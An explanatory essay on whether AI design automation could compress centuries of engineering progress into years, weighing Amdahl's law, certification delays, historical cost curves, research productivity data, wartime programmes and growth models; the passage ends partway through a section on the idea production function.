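# Could AI design automation compress centuries of engineering progress into a few years?

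## What it would mean to compress centuries of engineering

Design automation is the use of software, now including AI, to produce or improve engineering designs with little human work. In chip design, programs that check a circuit's logic against stated requirements date from the 1980s, and languages that generate a whole family of related circuits from one description date from the 2010s. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) traces this history up to the AI agents of the past three years. Newer tools cover more of the work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* that its models help engineers design, simulate and build physical products, and that its own teams already use them to try out ideas faster.

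Much engineering progress is incremental innovation, meaning many small improvements to an existing kind of product. A new jet engine, for example, burns a little less fuel than the one before it. If AI can do the design work for each improvement in hours, a century's worth of improvements might arrive within a few years. But finished designs could also be held up by testing, manufacturing and regulatory approval, if these take as long as they do now. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how much engineering time goes to design and how much to these other steps.

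### One product generation

A product generation is one full round of design, testing, approval and production. For an airliner, engineers typically set the requirements, draw up a design, then build prototypes and test them on the ground and in the air. A regulator decides whether the design is safe, and the manufacturer sets up a factory to produce it. Airlines then fly the aircraft for years and find out what wears, what leaks and what costs too much to maintain. The designers of the next version start from those findings.

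Little of this is design in the narrow sense. *How it Works* (2026), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, divides aircraft certification into seven phases. In the first three, the manufacturer applies, agrees with the agency on which rules the aircraft must meet, and plans how to show that it does. The agency then audits the factory, inspects the prototypes and oversees the flight tests. Finally, it grants separate approvals for the design and for making the aircraft in quantity. NASA runs its space projects through a similar sequence, and at decision points between phases a project goes ahead, tries again after fixing problems, or ends.

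Boeing's 777X shows how long one round can last. Boeing announced it in 2013 and began flight tests in 2020. In July 2026, *Emirates dice que no está dispuesta a aceptar ninguno de los primeros* (Wicho, 2026) still gave mid-2027 as the expected entry into service, seven years later than Boeing had first planned. By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification was heading for another delay. This is an unusually slow case, but most of those years came after the point where a faster designer could have helped much.

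### Shortening each generation

The compression factor is the number of years some amount of progress would have taken at the old pace, divided by the years it takes with AI. A century of progress in ten years is a factor of 10, and two centuries in five years is a factor of 40. The numerator is always an estimate, because no one can observe how long the same progress would have taken without AI, and estimating it requires a definition of a year's progress. Wang similarly argues that the question of how many times faster hardware development is than it was forty years ago has no definite answer unless the product, its complexity, the staff and the standard of acceptance stay comparable.

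For a single generation the arithmetic is simple, and it comes from computing. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part takes up time. Let p be the share of the total time that gets faster, and s the number of times faster it gets. Set the old total at 1. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, the accelerated part now takes p/s, and the overall speed-up S is the old total divided by the new one:

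S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches its ceiling, 1/(1 − p). The part that is not sped up is a bottleneck because it limits the overall speedup however fast the other steps become.

Suppose a development programme takes ten years: three for design, four for testing, two for approval and one for setting up production. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes about four months and the whole programme takes 7.3 years, which is 1.37 times faster. Making design instant would save less than four more months. The programme would then take seven years, 1.43 times faster than before. A tenfold speedup requires shortening at least 90% of the original time. Design, testing and approval make up exactly 90% here, so all three would have to take no time, leaving only the year of production set-up. If those three stages ran a hundred times faster,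 the programme would be 9.2 times faster.

The figures in the example are invented, but estimates for real fields give similar results. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which gives a maximum speed-up of about 1.4 times, and perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which gives 10 times. Wang works through a chip project that ends with a tested device, assuming each of five stages takes a certain share of the time and speeds up by a certain amount. In the middle scenario, design becomes four times faster and verification (checking the design against its requirements) twice as fast, but fabrication hardly changes, and the whole project becomes 1.47 times faster. In the most favourable scenario, it becomes twice as fast. Wang states that these inputs are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a large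 gain at one stage can produce only a modest gain for the whole project.

In a small experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), undergraduates had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering aid (MIT News, *Can AI build a jet engine?*, 2026). Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs the university's gas turbine laboratory, concluded that AI can speed up such work substantially, but that manufacturing, rather than design or analysis, remained the bottleneck.

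Amdahl's formula assumes that stages run one after another, but NASA (1994) warned that its own project life cycle is an idealization whose stages are unlikely to be strictly sequential. Some parts of a system are already being tested while others are still being designed. When stages overlap, the longest chain of dependent steps determines how long the project takes, and speeding up a task outside that chain saves no time. The chain consists of serial time, which must pass in sequence and which extra workers or money cannot shorten.

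The formula also holds p fixed, which may be too pessimistic, because a better design can shorten the stages after it. If a chip comes back from the factory with a fault, the team must correct it and pay for another round of fabrication. Getting the design right the first time therefore saves months that would not have been counted as design time. Wang thinks that avoiding such repeats may matter more than speeding up any single stage. AI can also lengthen later stages by producing more candidate designs than the test equipment and reviewers can handle. Duraisamy grants that the shares might shift once AI passes some threshold, but still holds that aviation will "under no circumstances" see a tenfold speed-up.

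### Skipping generations

That last conclusion needs a premise beyond Amdahl's law, which limits how quickly one can finish a fixed job but not how much improvement the job contains. In the aviation example, Duraisamy pairs the 1.4-fold speed-up with a 1.1-fold gain in fuel efficiency, and so assumes that an AI-designed aircraft would improve on its predecessor by about as much as new aircraft usually do.

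Without that premise, the result changes a good deal. In the same ten-year programme, design becomes instant, but testing, approval and production still take seven years. If a single AI-designed generation contains the gains of ten human generations, it delivers in seven years what would otherwise have taken 100, a compression factor of about 14.

Computer scientists call a version of this reply Gustafson's law. With more processors, people tend to solve bigger problems in the same time rather than the same problem faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, applies the idea to AI agents, but only for routine problems, where no one has to work out anything new. People disagree about whether ten generations of aircraft or engines amount to a large routine problem.

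Whether AI could skip generations of a product depends on what engineers would have learned from building them. Some improvements from one version to the next only require more design work, because engineers with limited staff and a deadline tried a few dozen options and left the rest for later. An AI system that searches millions of options could find those improvements at once. But other improvements depend on facts that emerged only when somebody built and used the product, such as a seal wearing faster than the simulation predicted or people handling the machine in a way its designers never imagined. Simulations depend on such facts too. Engineers come to trust them through validation, which means checking against physical measurements that a simulation or design behaves as predicted, and a design ten generations ahead may lie well outside the range in which anyone has done this checking.

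Suppose a century of gains requires building several generations, because engineers learn something from each one that they need for the next. The table shows the result for the ten-year programme with instant design, first with the remaining seven years unchanged and then with them halved.

| Built generations needed for 100 years of gains | Compression factor, 7 years each | Compression factor, 3.5 years each |
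|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 28.6 |

Faster testing and bigger steps multiply each other, so neither has to be extreme for the combined speedup to be large. Three built generations at three and a half years each would deliver a century of progress in about ten years. The top row shows the sceptic's case, in which every human generation taught something indispensable. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, leans towards the bottom rows for biology. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because he thinks experiments and hardware need a minimum number of rounds, though a great deal can happen in parallel within each round.

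Bigger steps may also make each round longer, which the table leaves out. Boeing's 737 MAX differed in only minor ways from the version before it, so the FAA certified it as an amendment to an existing type. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, amendments typically take three to five years, and a new type of aircraft can take between five and nine. A design that jumped ten generations would presumably count as new in nearly every part, and its makers would have to show that each novel feature was as safe as what it replaced. The longer certification would then offset some of the time saved by skipping generations, though on these figures far from all of it.

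### Three claims that people run together

"AI will speed up engineering" can mean that engineers produce designs faster. It can also mean that the best available product improves faster, which requires someone to build and test the new designs. Or it can mean that the world changes faster because people buy and use the better products. Faster design is the easiest of the three to achieve and measure, and people often cite evidence of it as if it also showed the other two.

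The chief executive of the start-up Lila Sciences told Brodsky, in *The scientific sprint*, that its automated laboratory had taken four months to find new catalysts for making hydrogen, a task that experts had estimated would take a decade by conventional methods. Taken at face value, that is a compression factor of 30, and it covers experiments as well as design. But the decade is an estimate of work that nobody did, and the four months cover only the discovery of a material. Lila does not plan to commercialize clean energy itself and looks to established companies to bring its discoveries to market. The factor of 30 does not include the time those companies will need.

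Deploying a new design adds delays that don't arise in the laboratory. For aviation, Duraisamy lists building new supply chains and production lines, retraining pilots, and replacing fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An airline that replaces one in twenty-five of its aircraft each year needs more than twelve years to replace half its fleet, however quickly the new aircraft was designed. Rapid improvement could even slow adoption for a while if buyers wait for the next version.

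People who expect great compression include the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) foresees a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The doubters include the economist Benjamin Jones, Duraisamy, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. In Jones's models, the slowest research tasks limit the pace of progress. Wolf told readers to expect "a country of yes-men on servers", arguing that real breakthroughs come from people who challenge what everyone believes. That may be right, but it is a weaker objection when applied to incremental innovation, because most incremental steps don't require challenging accepted beliefs.

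Measuring compression requires a baseline, which historical records of how fast products have improved can provide. Evidence for s, the speed-up of design, comes from tests of AI systems on engineering tasks and from company reports, which cover real products but only those the company chose to publicize. Estimating p requires records of how long testing and approval take and why. These will differ between fields, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical subjects may speed up first because a computer can easily check a proof. Software is a useful comparison because it also needs little physical testing. If producing code faster doesn't yield better programs sooner, something other than physical testing and regulation is holding progress back.

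The number of generations that AI could skip is the hardest quantity to estimate, and the large compression factors depend on it. No one has observed it directly. The closest thing to a measurement comes from laboratories that make the materials and proteins AI systems propose and count how many behave as predicted. This is relevant because a designer whose first attempts usually work needs fewer generations in between. Economic models can combine all these quantities into a rate of progress, but the result depends heavily on how far the modeller assumes abundant design work can replace scarce experiments. Forecasts and surveys record informed people's judgments about the same uncertain inputs, and they are weakest as evidence where the forecasters have no past case to go by.

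## How fast engineering has improved in the past

Estimating how much AI could compress engineering progress requires knowing how fast engineering improved in the past. Researchers have collected yearly costs for dozens of products, in a few cases over about 40 years. Most of these products became cheaper by a roughly steady percentage each year, but that percentage varied enormously between products. It was about 2% for primary aluminium and about 40% for transistors. At these rates, another century of progress would be a modest improvement for aluminium but a physically implausible one for transistors.

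### Experience curves and Moore's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that an aeroplane cost less to build the more of them a factory had already built. The general form, Wright's law or the experience curve, is that each doubling of cumulative output (everything made so far) cuts the unit cost by a fixed share:

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative output, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how steeply cost falls as output grows. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Analysts commonly estimate that the cost of solar modules falls by about 20% per doubling, which makes w about 0.32. At that rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes a little over ten doublings, or about 1,300 times as much cumulative output.

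Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Generalized to other products, it makes cost fall by a constant percentage a year, however much anyone produces:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

Solar power fits this fairly well too. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) puts the cost of one watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Module prices have fallen about 10% a year since 1980. Battery pack prices fell faster, from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF, which works out at 16% a year. They then rose 5% to $117 in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery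 Prices Shot Up* attributes the rise to demand for grid storage and to trade disruptions, so the technology had presumably not got worse. Because prices also depend on tariffs and profit margins, a single year's change is weak evidence about technological progress, and Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) counts only one other rise since 2010.

Wright's law and Moore's law have different consequences for AI. If costs fall because factories make more, as in Wright's law, a faster designer achieves little until production and sales also rise a great deal. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better ways of making a fixed design, not new designs. Moore's law describes improvement as a function of time alone and has no term for effort.

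It has proved hard to tell which law best predicts how a technology's costs will change. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It fitted each law to data from before a past date, then compared the predicted later costs with the actual ones. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A formula based only on yearly output, which captures economies of scale, did slightly worse at short range. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law did only slightly better.

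Devendra Sahal explained this near-tie in the 1970s. If cumulative output grows exponentially, as e^(gt), Moore's law and Wright's law give the same curve, with w = m/g. Solar modules, with m = 0.10 and w = 0.32, would fit both laws if output grew by about 36% a year. Nagy and colleagues found that output grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology they examined, so it is hard to tell from ordinary peacetime data whether production causes costs to fall or merely accompanies the fall.

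### What a century amounts to

Farmer and Lafond also asked how far anyone can trust these trends to continue. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is that year's shock. Shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less accurate further into the future. The two researchers made more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only six years of cost data for each. The errors grew about as the model predicted, once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years. At the longest range, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, so the result applies only to technologies that were measurably improving.

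The table converts several of their rates into percentages and extends them over a century, much further than any of the series runs.

| Product | Years of data | Yearly change in unit cost | Fall over 100 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 5 × 10²¹-fold |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 22,000-fold |
| Polystyrene | 26 | −6% | 400-fold |
| Geothermal electricity | 26 | −5% | 150-fold |
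| Primary aluminium | 40 | −2% | 7-fold |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | 20 | +14% | none |

It is unrealistic to expect the gains projected in the transistor row, however fast engineering progresses. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, so some of the apparent regress in the nuclear row reflects improvements that the cost figure doesn't measure.

For airliners, fuel burn is a better measure of progress than purchase cost. *Fuel Efficiency Trends for New Commercial Jet Aircraft* (Kharina and Rutherford, International Council on Clean Transportation, 2015) estimated that the fuel burn of the average new jet fell by about 45% between 1968 and 2014, or 1.3% a year. A century at that pace would cut fuel burn by 73%. A compression factor of 10 would mean achieving that in a decade, if a cut that large is physically possible.

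Direct measurements of this kind cover a few dozen technologies. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists 28, with rates of improvement between 3% and 65% a year. Singh, Triulzi and Magee used patents to estimate rates for nearly all other technologies in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They sorted five million US patents into 1,757 technologies and calculated how central each technology's patents are in the citation network, meaning how often they lie on a path that connects other inventions. They found that among 30 technologies with measured performance, those with more central patents had improved faster, and they used that relation to estimate rates for the rest.

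Estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for network-management software. A few very fast fields raise the mean to 19.2%, but more than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year. Integrated circuits improve by 36.5% a year, and only about one in nine technologies improves faster. The 20 fastest all involve software. Among heavier kinds of engineering, the estimates are 6.5% for oil and gas drilling, 8.8% for electric motors and 14% for internal combustion engines.

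That last figure is far above any improvement that drivers have noticed in their fuel bills. It could still be right, because the method measures performance per unit of something else, such as power per kilogram, but it shows how much a "year of progress" depends on the quantity measured. Singh and colleagues also found that the number of patents in a field, a rough proxy for research effort, explained only about 2% of the variation in rates of improvement. This suggests that how fast a field improves depends more on the kind of technology than on how many people work on it. But it is weak evidence about AI, because it compares different fields rather than the same field before and after a surge of effort.

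Smooth long-run curves also hide switches from one technology to another. Individual technologies typically improve slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as a chain of these S-shaped curves, with each new technique taking over from the last. Singh and colleagues are less convinced that the levelling-off is real, and cite cases in which it affected only one firm or did not last. If it is real, speeding up incremental innovation a hundredfold would bring a technology to the top of its current curve sooner, but progress would then stall until someone found the next technology.

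### More research for the same progress

Steady improvement can also hide a steep rise in the effort behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. The economists measured effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure therefore also includes spending on laboratories and equipment.

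For computer chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that transistor density grew at a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, and adds up research spending by about 40 semiconductor firms and equipment makers. Research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's spending put the fall at between 8-fold and 26-fold.

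Crops mostly followed the same pattern. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection reduces the fall to 12-fold. By this broader measure, cotton was an exception because the productivity of its research rose 1.3% a year.

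Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity across the US economy as growth in total factor productivity (TFP) divided by research effort. TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and TFP growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

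Suppose the decline continues, and that it comes from progress already made rather than the passing of time. A century of growth at the old pace would then take about 3,800 times as much research as the country now does in a year, most of it towards the end. Doing that research in ten years would take an average of 380 times today's effort, which is more people than any country could hire. Economists use growth models to study whether AI could supply the equivalent, and some of those models take their parameters from this paper.

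Extra research effort should go much further in chips than in the average industry. The difficulty of improving chips rose quickly over time, but it rose less per unit of progress than in any other area in the study. The economists estimate that each doubling of chip density made further growth about 15% harder to achieve, while a doubling of economy-wide productivity made it more than ten times harder.

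*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes that ideas have become scarce. It tracks patenting across all US firms for 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research spending increased on average, while firms' growth, after controlling for their patents, declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, attributes the decline to markets in which better firms no longer take customers from weaker ones. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that if ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, more and better researchers are the obvious remedy. On Fort and colleagues' account, adding many AI researchers would strengthen the production of ideas, which is the part of the process that already works.

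Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas because a firm can split one invention into several patents. However, Asterisk reports that the result also holds for the patents that later inventors built on most. The objection applies most to the figure for the whole economy and much less to the figure for chips, because transistor density is a physical property of the product.

### Design software before AI

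Chip makers automated much of their design work during the decades that Bloom and colleagues studied. In the early 1970s, engineers drew circuit layouts by hand. By the 1990s, software could turn a written description of what a circuit should do into logic gates and arrange them on the chip. Late in that decade, Sematech, the US chip industry's research consortium, estimated that a designer's output was growing by about 21% a year, while the number of transistors that fit on a chip was growing by 58% a year. At 21% a year, designers become almost seven times as productive in a decade.

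That is a large gain from design automation, and the industry used it to design bigger chips. Transistor density kept doubling about every two years, as it had when people drew layouts by hand, because density depends mainly on the factory. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, according to *The real cost of sequencing*. The software kept design from becoming the bottleneck, since nobody could have designed chips that used all those transistors without it, but it did not make density double any faster.

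Aircraft development became slower. Boeing's engineers drew the 747 by hand, and it entered service in January 1970, less than four years after the company launched the programme. The 777, the first airliner that Boeing designed entirely on computers, took almost five years, from October 1990 to June 1995. The 787 took about seven years, from 2004 to 2011, and the 777X has been in development for 13 years and has not yet reached an airline.

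Boeing used the software to try to halve changes, errors and rework on the 777, and reported cutting them by more than half. Flow simulation, which computes how air moves around a shape, replaced many physical models. *Thirty Years of Development and Application of CFD at Boeing Commercial Airplanes* (Johnson, Tinoco and Yu, 2005) describes a drop from 77 wings tested in wind tunnels for the 767 to 11 for the 787.

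Factors other than better software could explain why the programmes grew longer. Newer aircraft are more complicated, regulators ask for more evidence, and Boeing left far more of the 787 to its suppliers than it had of earlier models. Without simulation, the 787 might have taken ten years or burned more fuel. Still, cutting the number of wing models by 85% did not visibly shorten the programme, which is roughly what one would expect from Amdahl's formula if wing design was never a large share of the time.

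The comparison with AI has a serious gap, though. Drawing software recorded engineers' decisions, and simulation predicted how a proposed shape would behave, but people still chose what to try next, and every cycle waited for them. An AI system that makes those choices removes a step that all the earlier tools left in place. No cost curve or programme history includes such a case, so none can be used to estimate how much it would compress engineering progress. They do show how factories, regulators and test programmes responded when design became cheaper, and that precedent is discouraging.

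### Crash programmes

In wartime, governments have tried to speed up engineering by spending freely and accepting risk, while designers worked with ordinary tools. The most famous case in manufacturing is the Liberty ship, a standard American cargo vessel of the Second World War. The first took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks.

Almost none of the gains in Liberty shipbuilding came from new design. The ship was adapted from a British freighter with an old-fashioned steam engine, and the planners chose that engine because many factories could make it. The yards saved time by welding together large sections built elsewhere, instead of riveting plates one by one as earlier shipbuilders had. Some hulls then cracked in cold water, and a few ships broke in two. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) showed that part of the gain others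 had credited to experience came from heavy investment in the yards and from falling quality.

War production also helps to separate Wright's law from Moore's, because military orders rather than falling prices drove the growth in output. Singh and colleagues cite Lafond and others (2020), who found that accumulated production and a separate trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in costs of American military products in the same war. If that holds more widely, roughly half of the historical improvement did not depend on making more units, and faster design could in principle speed up that half.

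In 1943 a small Lockheed team designed and built the prototype of the P-80 jet fighter around a British engine in 143 days, and it first flew in January 1944. Making the aircraft dependable took longer. Crashes that followed fuel-pump failures killed Lockheed's chief test pilot in October 1944 and the leading American fighter ace in August 1945. Four P-80s reached Europe before Germany surrendered, but none was used in combat there.

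The Manhattan Project went from an army programme in mid-1942 to a nuclear explosion in July 1945. Its managers spent more money to save time, pursuing several ways of producing bomb material at once and starting to build full-size plants before the research behind them was complete. Building early nearly failed at Hanford, in Washington state, where the first large plutonium reactor shut down soon after starting in September 1944 because xenon, a fission product, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Nobody had foreseen this, but the engineers at DuPont had insisted on room for about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists' design required, and loading them restored the reaction.

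A cautious margin of that kind can substitute for knowledge that nobody has yet, but it has drawbacks. Accumulating uranium and plutonium was the one thing the Manhattan Project could speed up only so far, and it set the date of the first bombs. The project also compressed only one generation of one product, and no crash programme has delivered ten successive generations of anything in the time one normally takes.

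### Learning by using

In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economist Nathan Rosenberg gave the name "learning by using" to knowledge that appears only once customers operate a product. Aircraft were his main example. When jet airliners were new, nobody knew how long their engines would run safely, so airlines took them apart at short fixed intervals. The parts were often sound, so the airlines lengthened the intervals. This made the engines cheaper to run without a redesign.

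Jet engines last far longer than they did in the 1940s. The Junkers engine in Germany's first jet fighter often lasted only 10 to 25 hours, partly because the country was short of nickel and chromium for heat-resistant alloys. A good airliner engine today can run for more than 20,000 hours before it is removed for overhaul. Much of this improvement came from laboratories and design offices, which developed better alloys and hollow, air-cooled blades. AI could plausibly speed up that work, but the improvement also depended on engineers finding out which parts failed first.

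Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan entered airline service in January 2016 and burned about 16% less fuel than its predecessors, largely because a gearbox lets the big front fan turn more slowly than the turbine driving it. The gearbox was the most novel part and has worked well, but other parts caused problems in service. After a flight the main shaft cooled unevenly and bent very slightly, so pilots had to wait several minutes to restart the engine safely. In 2018 a redesigned seal caused engines to shut down in flight. Combustion chambers wore out early in hot, dusty places. In 2023 the manufacturer's parent company, RTX, disclosed that contaminated metal powder could cause cracks in turbine discs made since late 2015, and airlines had to remove hundreds of engines for inspection.

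A better designer might have avoided some of these problems. The bending shaft follows from known physics, so a sufficiently thorough simulation could have caught it. Wear from dust is harder to predict because the simulation needs data on how a particular region's dust affects a hot coating, and somebody has to collect that data. The contaminated powder was a factory fault, so no search through possible designs would have revealed it, although AI might have found it sooner in the inspection records.

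The disc problem took more than seven years to come to light. Flying more aircraft at once accumulates total flight hours faster, but each engine still ages at the same rate, so a flaw that appears only after an engine has flown thousands of flights takes just as long to show up. A manufacturer that launches the next generation before then risks building the same flaw into it.

### Electric motors in the factory

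Even a finished and reliable product can take decades to change an industry. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) traces how American factories adopted electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and it took roughly another two decades for them to reach half.

The reason was that factories had been built around steam power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the shafts. At first, many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the rest of the factory as it was, which saved some fuel but had few other benefits. The large gains came when each machine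 had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the others.

All of that required new factories, and the old ones still worked. David found that productivity growth in manufacturing didn't rise sharply until the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's power stations. He could link about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

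AI could shorten the part of such a delay that comes from design work. People took a generation of trial and error to work out the new factory layout. Change was also slow because the old buildings still had years of use left, which better design tools would not have altered. However, an owner will scrap a sound factory early if the replacement is enough of an improvement, so a single large jump in performance might spread faster than electric motors did.

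## Growth models that predict a century of progress in a decade

There is no past case to go by, so people who expect a century of progress in a decade argue from physics, the history of discovery, or economic models of research. The models give the most precise answer. Economists fitted a formula that links research effort to progress, using data from the past century, when effort grew by a few per cent a year. The forecast applies this formula to millions of times more effort, so it depends on whether the formula still holds that far outside the data.

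### Designing things before anyone can build them

Drexler made an early version of the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He thought AI could automate engineering without being able to pass for a person, because engineering requires an understanding of materials and machines rather than people. He also expected brain-like electronic devices to think about a million times faster than brains, because electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. At that rate, a century of one engineer's thinking would take less than an hour.

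A designer that fast would soon run out of things to design that existing factories can make. Drexler proposed "design ahead", which means designing products that known physics allows but that nobody can build yet. Once the manufacturing tools exist, many years of products can appear at once. He later called this exploratory engineering. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes him describing it as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law". Drexler's example was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out from known physics how rockets could leave the Earth.

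That example also shows that design ahead still leaves the building and testing to be done. Tsiolkovsky published a correct rocket equation in 1903, but engineers needed decades of building and testing to produce a working engine and guidance system, and the first satellite didn't fly until 1957.

Drexler expected manufacturing to speed up as well, through machines that assemble products from molecules under computer control. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) estimated that a 10-kilogram factory of this kind could make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less. Production would then take up very little of each product generation, and a designer could try a new version every day. By his account, a US National Research Council committee examined the idea in 2006, concluded that such factories' speed and error rates "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence",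 and asked for experiments. The fastest version of Drexler's argument still depends on such a factory, which nobody has built.

People close to Drexler gave much lower figures when they described results rather than thinking speed. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, wrote of machines that could design new products thousands of times faster than teams of human engineers. In the foreword to Drexler's book, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that fifty years could bring more change than had occurred since near-medieval times. If that means about 500 years, the compression factor is roughly 10. None of these figures comes from a model of how research works, but the drop from a million to ten is about what we would expect if most of the delay comes from steps other than thinking.

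### Ten times faster biology

Amodei's 2024 essay uses a different argument to predict a tenfold speedup. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct experiments through robots or people. His main prediction, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is that the progress biologists would otherwise make in the next 50 to 100 years would take 5 to 10 years.

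Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of something helps when everything else stays the same. An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, extra intelligence helps less when something else limits progress, and he acknowledges several such limits. Cells can only grow so fast, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and physics limits how many transistors fit on a chip.

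He estimates a tenfold speed-up within these limits by looking at where progress in biology comes from. He estimates that more than half of it comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, such as CRISPR gene editing, better microscopes or mRNA vaccines. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often with more talented researchers, because the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and years after they first became possible. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on each other, so many teams could pursue them at once.

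CRISPR is weaker support than Amodei suggests. He writes that people had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Researchers did notice the odd repeated DNA in 1987, but they didn't know it had anything to do with immunity. They suspected the connection in 2005, after sequencing many viruses, and confirmed it in 2007 by infecting bacteria. Better researchers might have asked for those experiments years sooner, but they would still have needed the results.

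It's also unclear how well the argument applies to engineering. A jet engine improves through hundreds of small changes, and no single new tool seems to account for half of them. Amodei lists hardware and materials science among the fields where the speed of the outside world limits progress, but he expects such limits to loosen over time as AI systems find ways around them. In biology, an experiment on cells might replace one on live animals. The engineering equivalent is a simulation accurate enough to replace a test rig, which people have been trying to build for decades with partial success.

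### The idea production function

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replaces these judgments with a calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from an idea production function, a formula that turns research effort and existing technology into a rate of progress:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which they measure by TFP, S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for crowding, since people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. They set λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.7 times faster, and multiplying it by a hundred makes progress about 32 times faster. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. They set it at 2.4, so each doubling of A makes progress 5.3 times slower for the same effort.

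Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 without crowding and at 2.4 with it. The second value is lower because part of the historical fall in research productivity then comes from having more researchers at once rather than from ideas running out.

The first step is to describe ordinary progress. The growth rate of A stays constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires

λ · (growth rate of S) = β · (growth rate of A)

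Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so productivity grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Over a century, this multiplies productivity by about 3.5. To achieve the same rise in a decade, productivity has to grow at about 12.5% a year.

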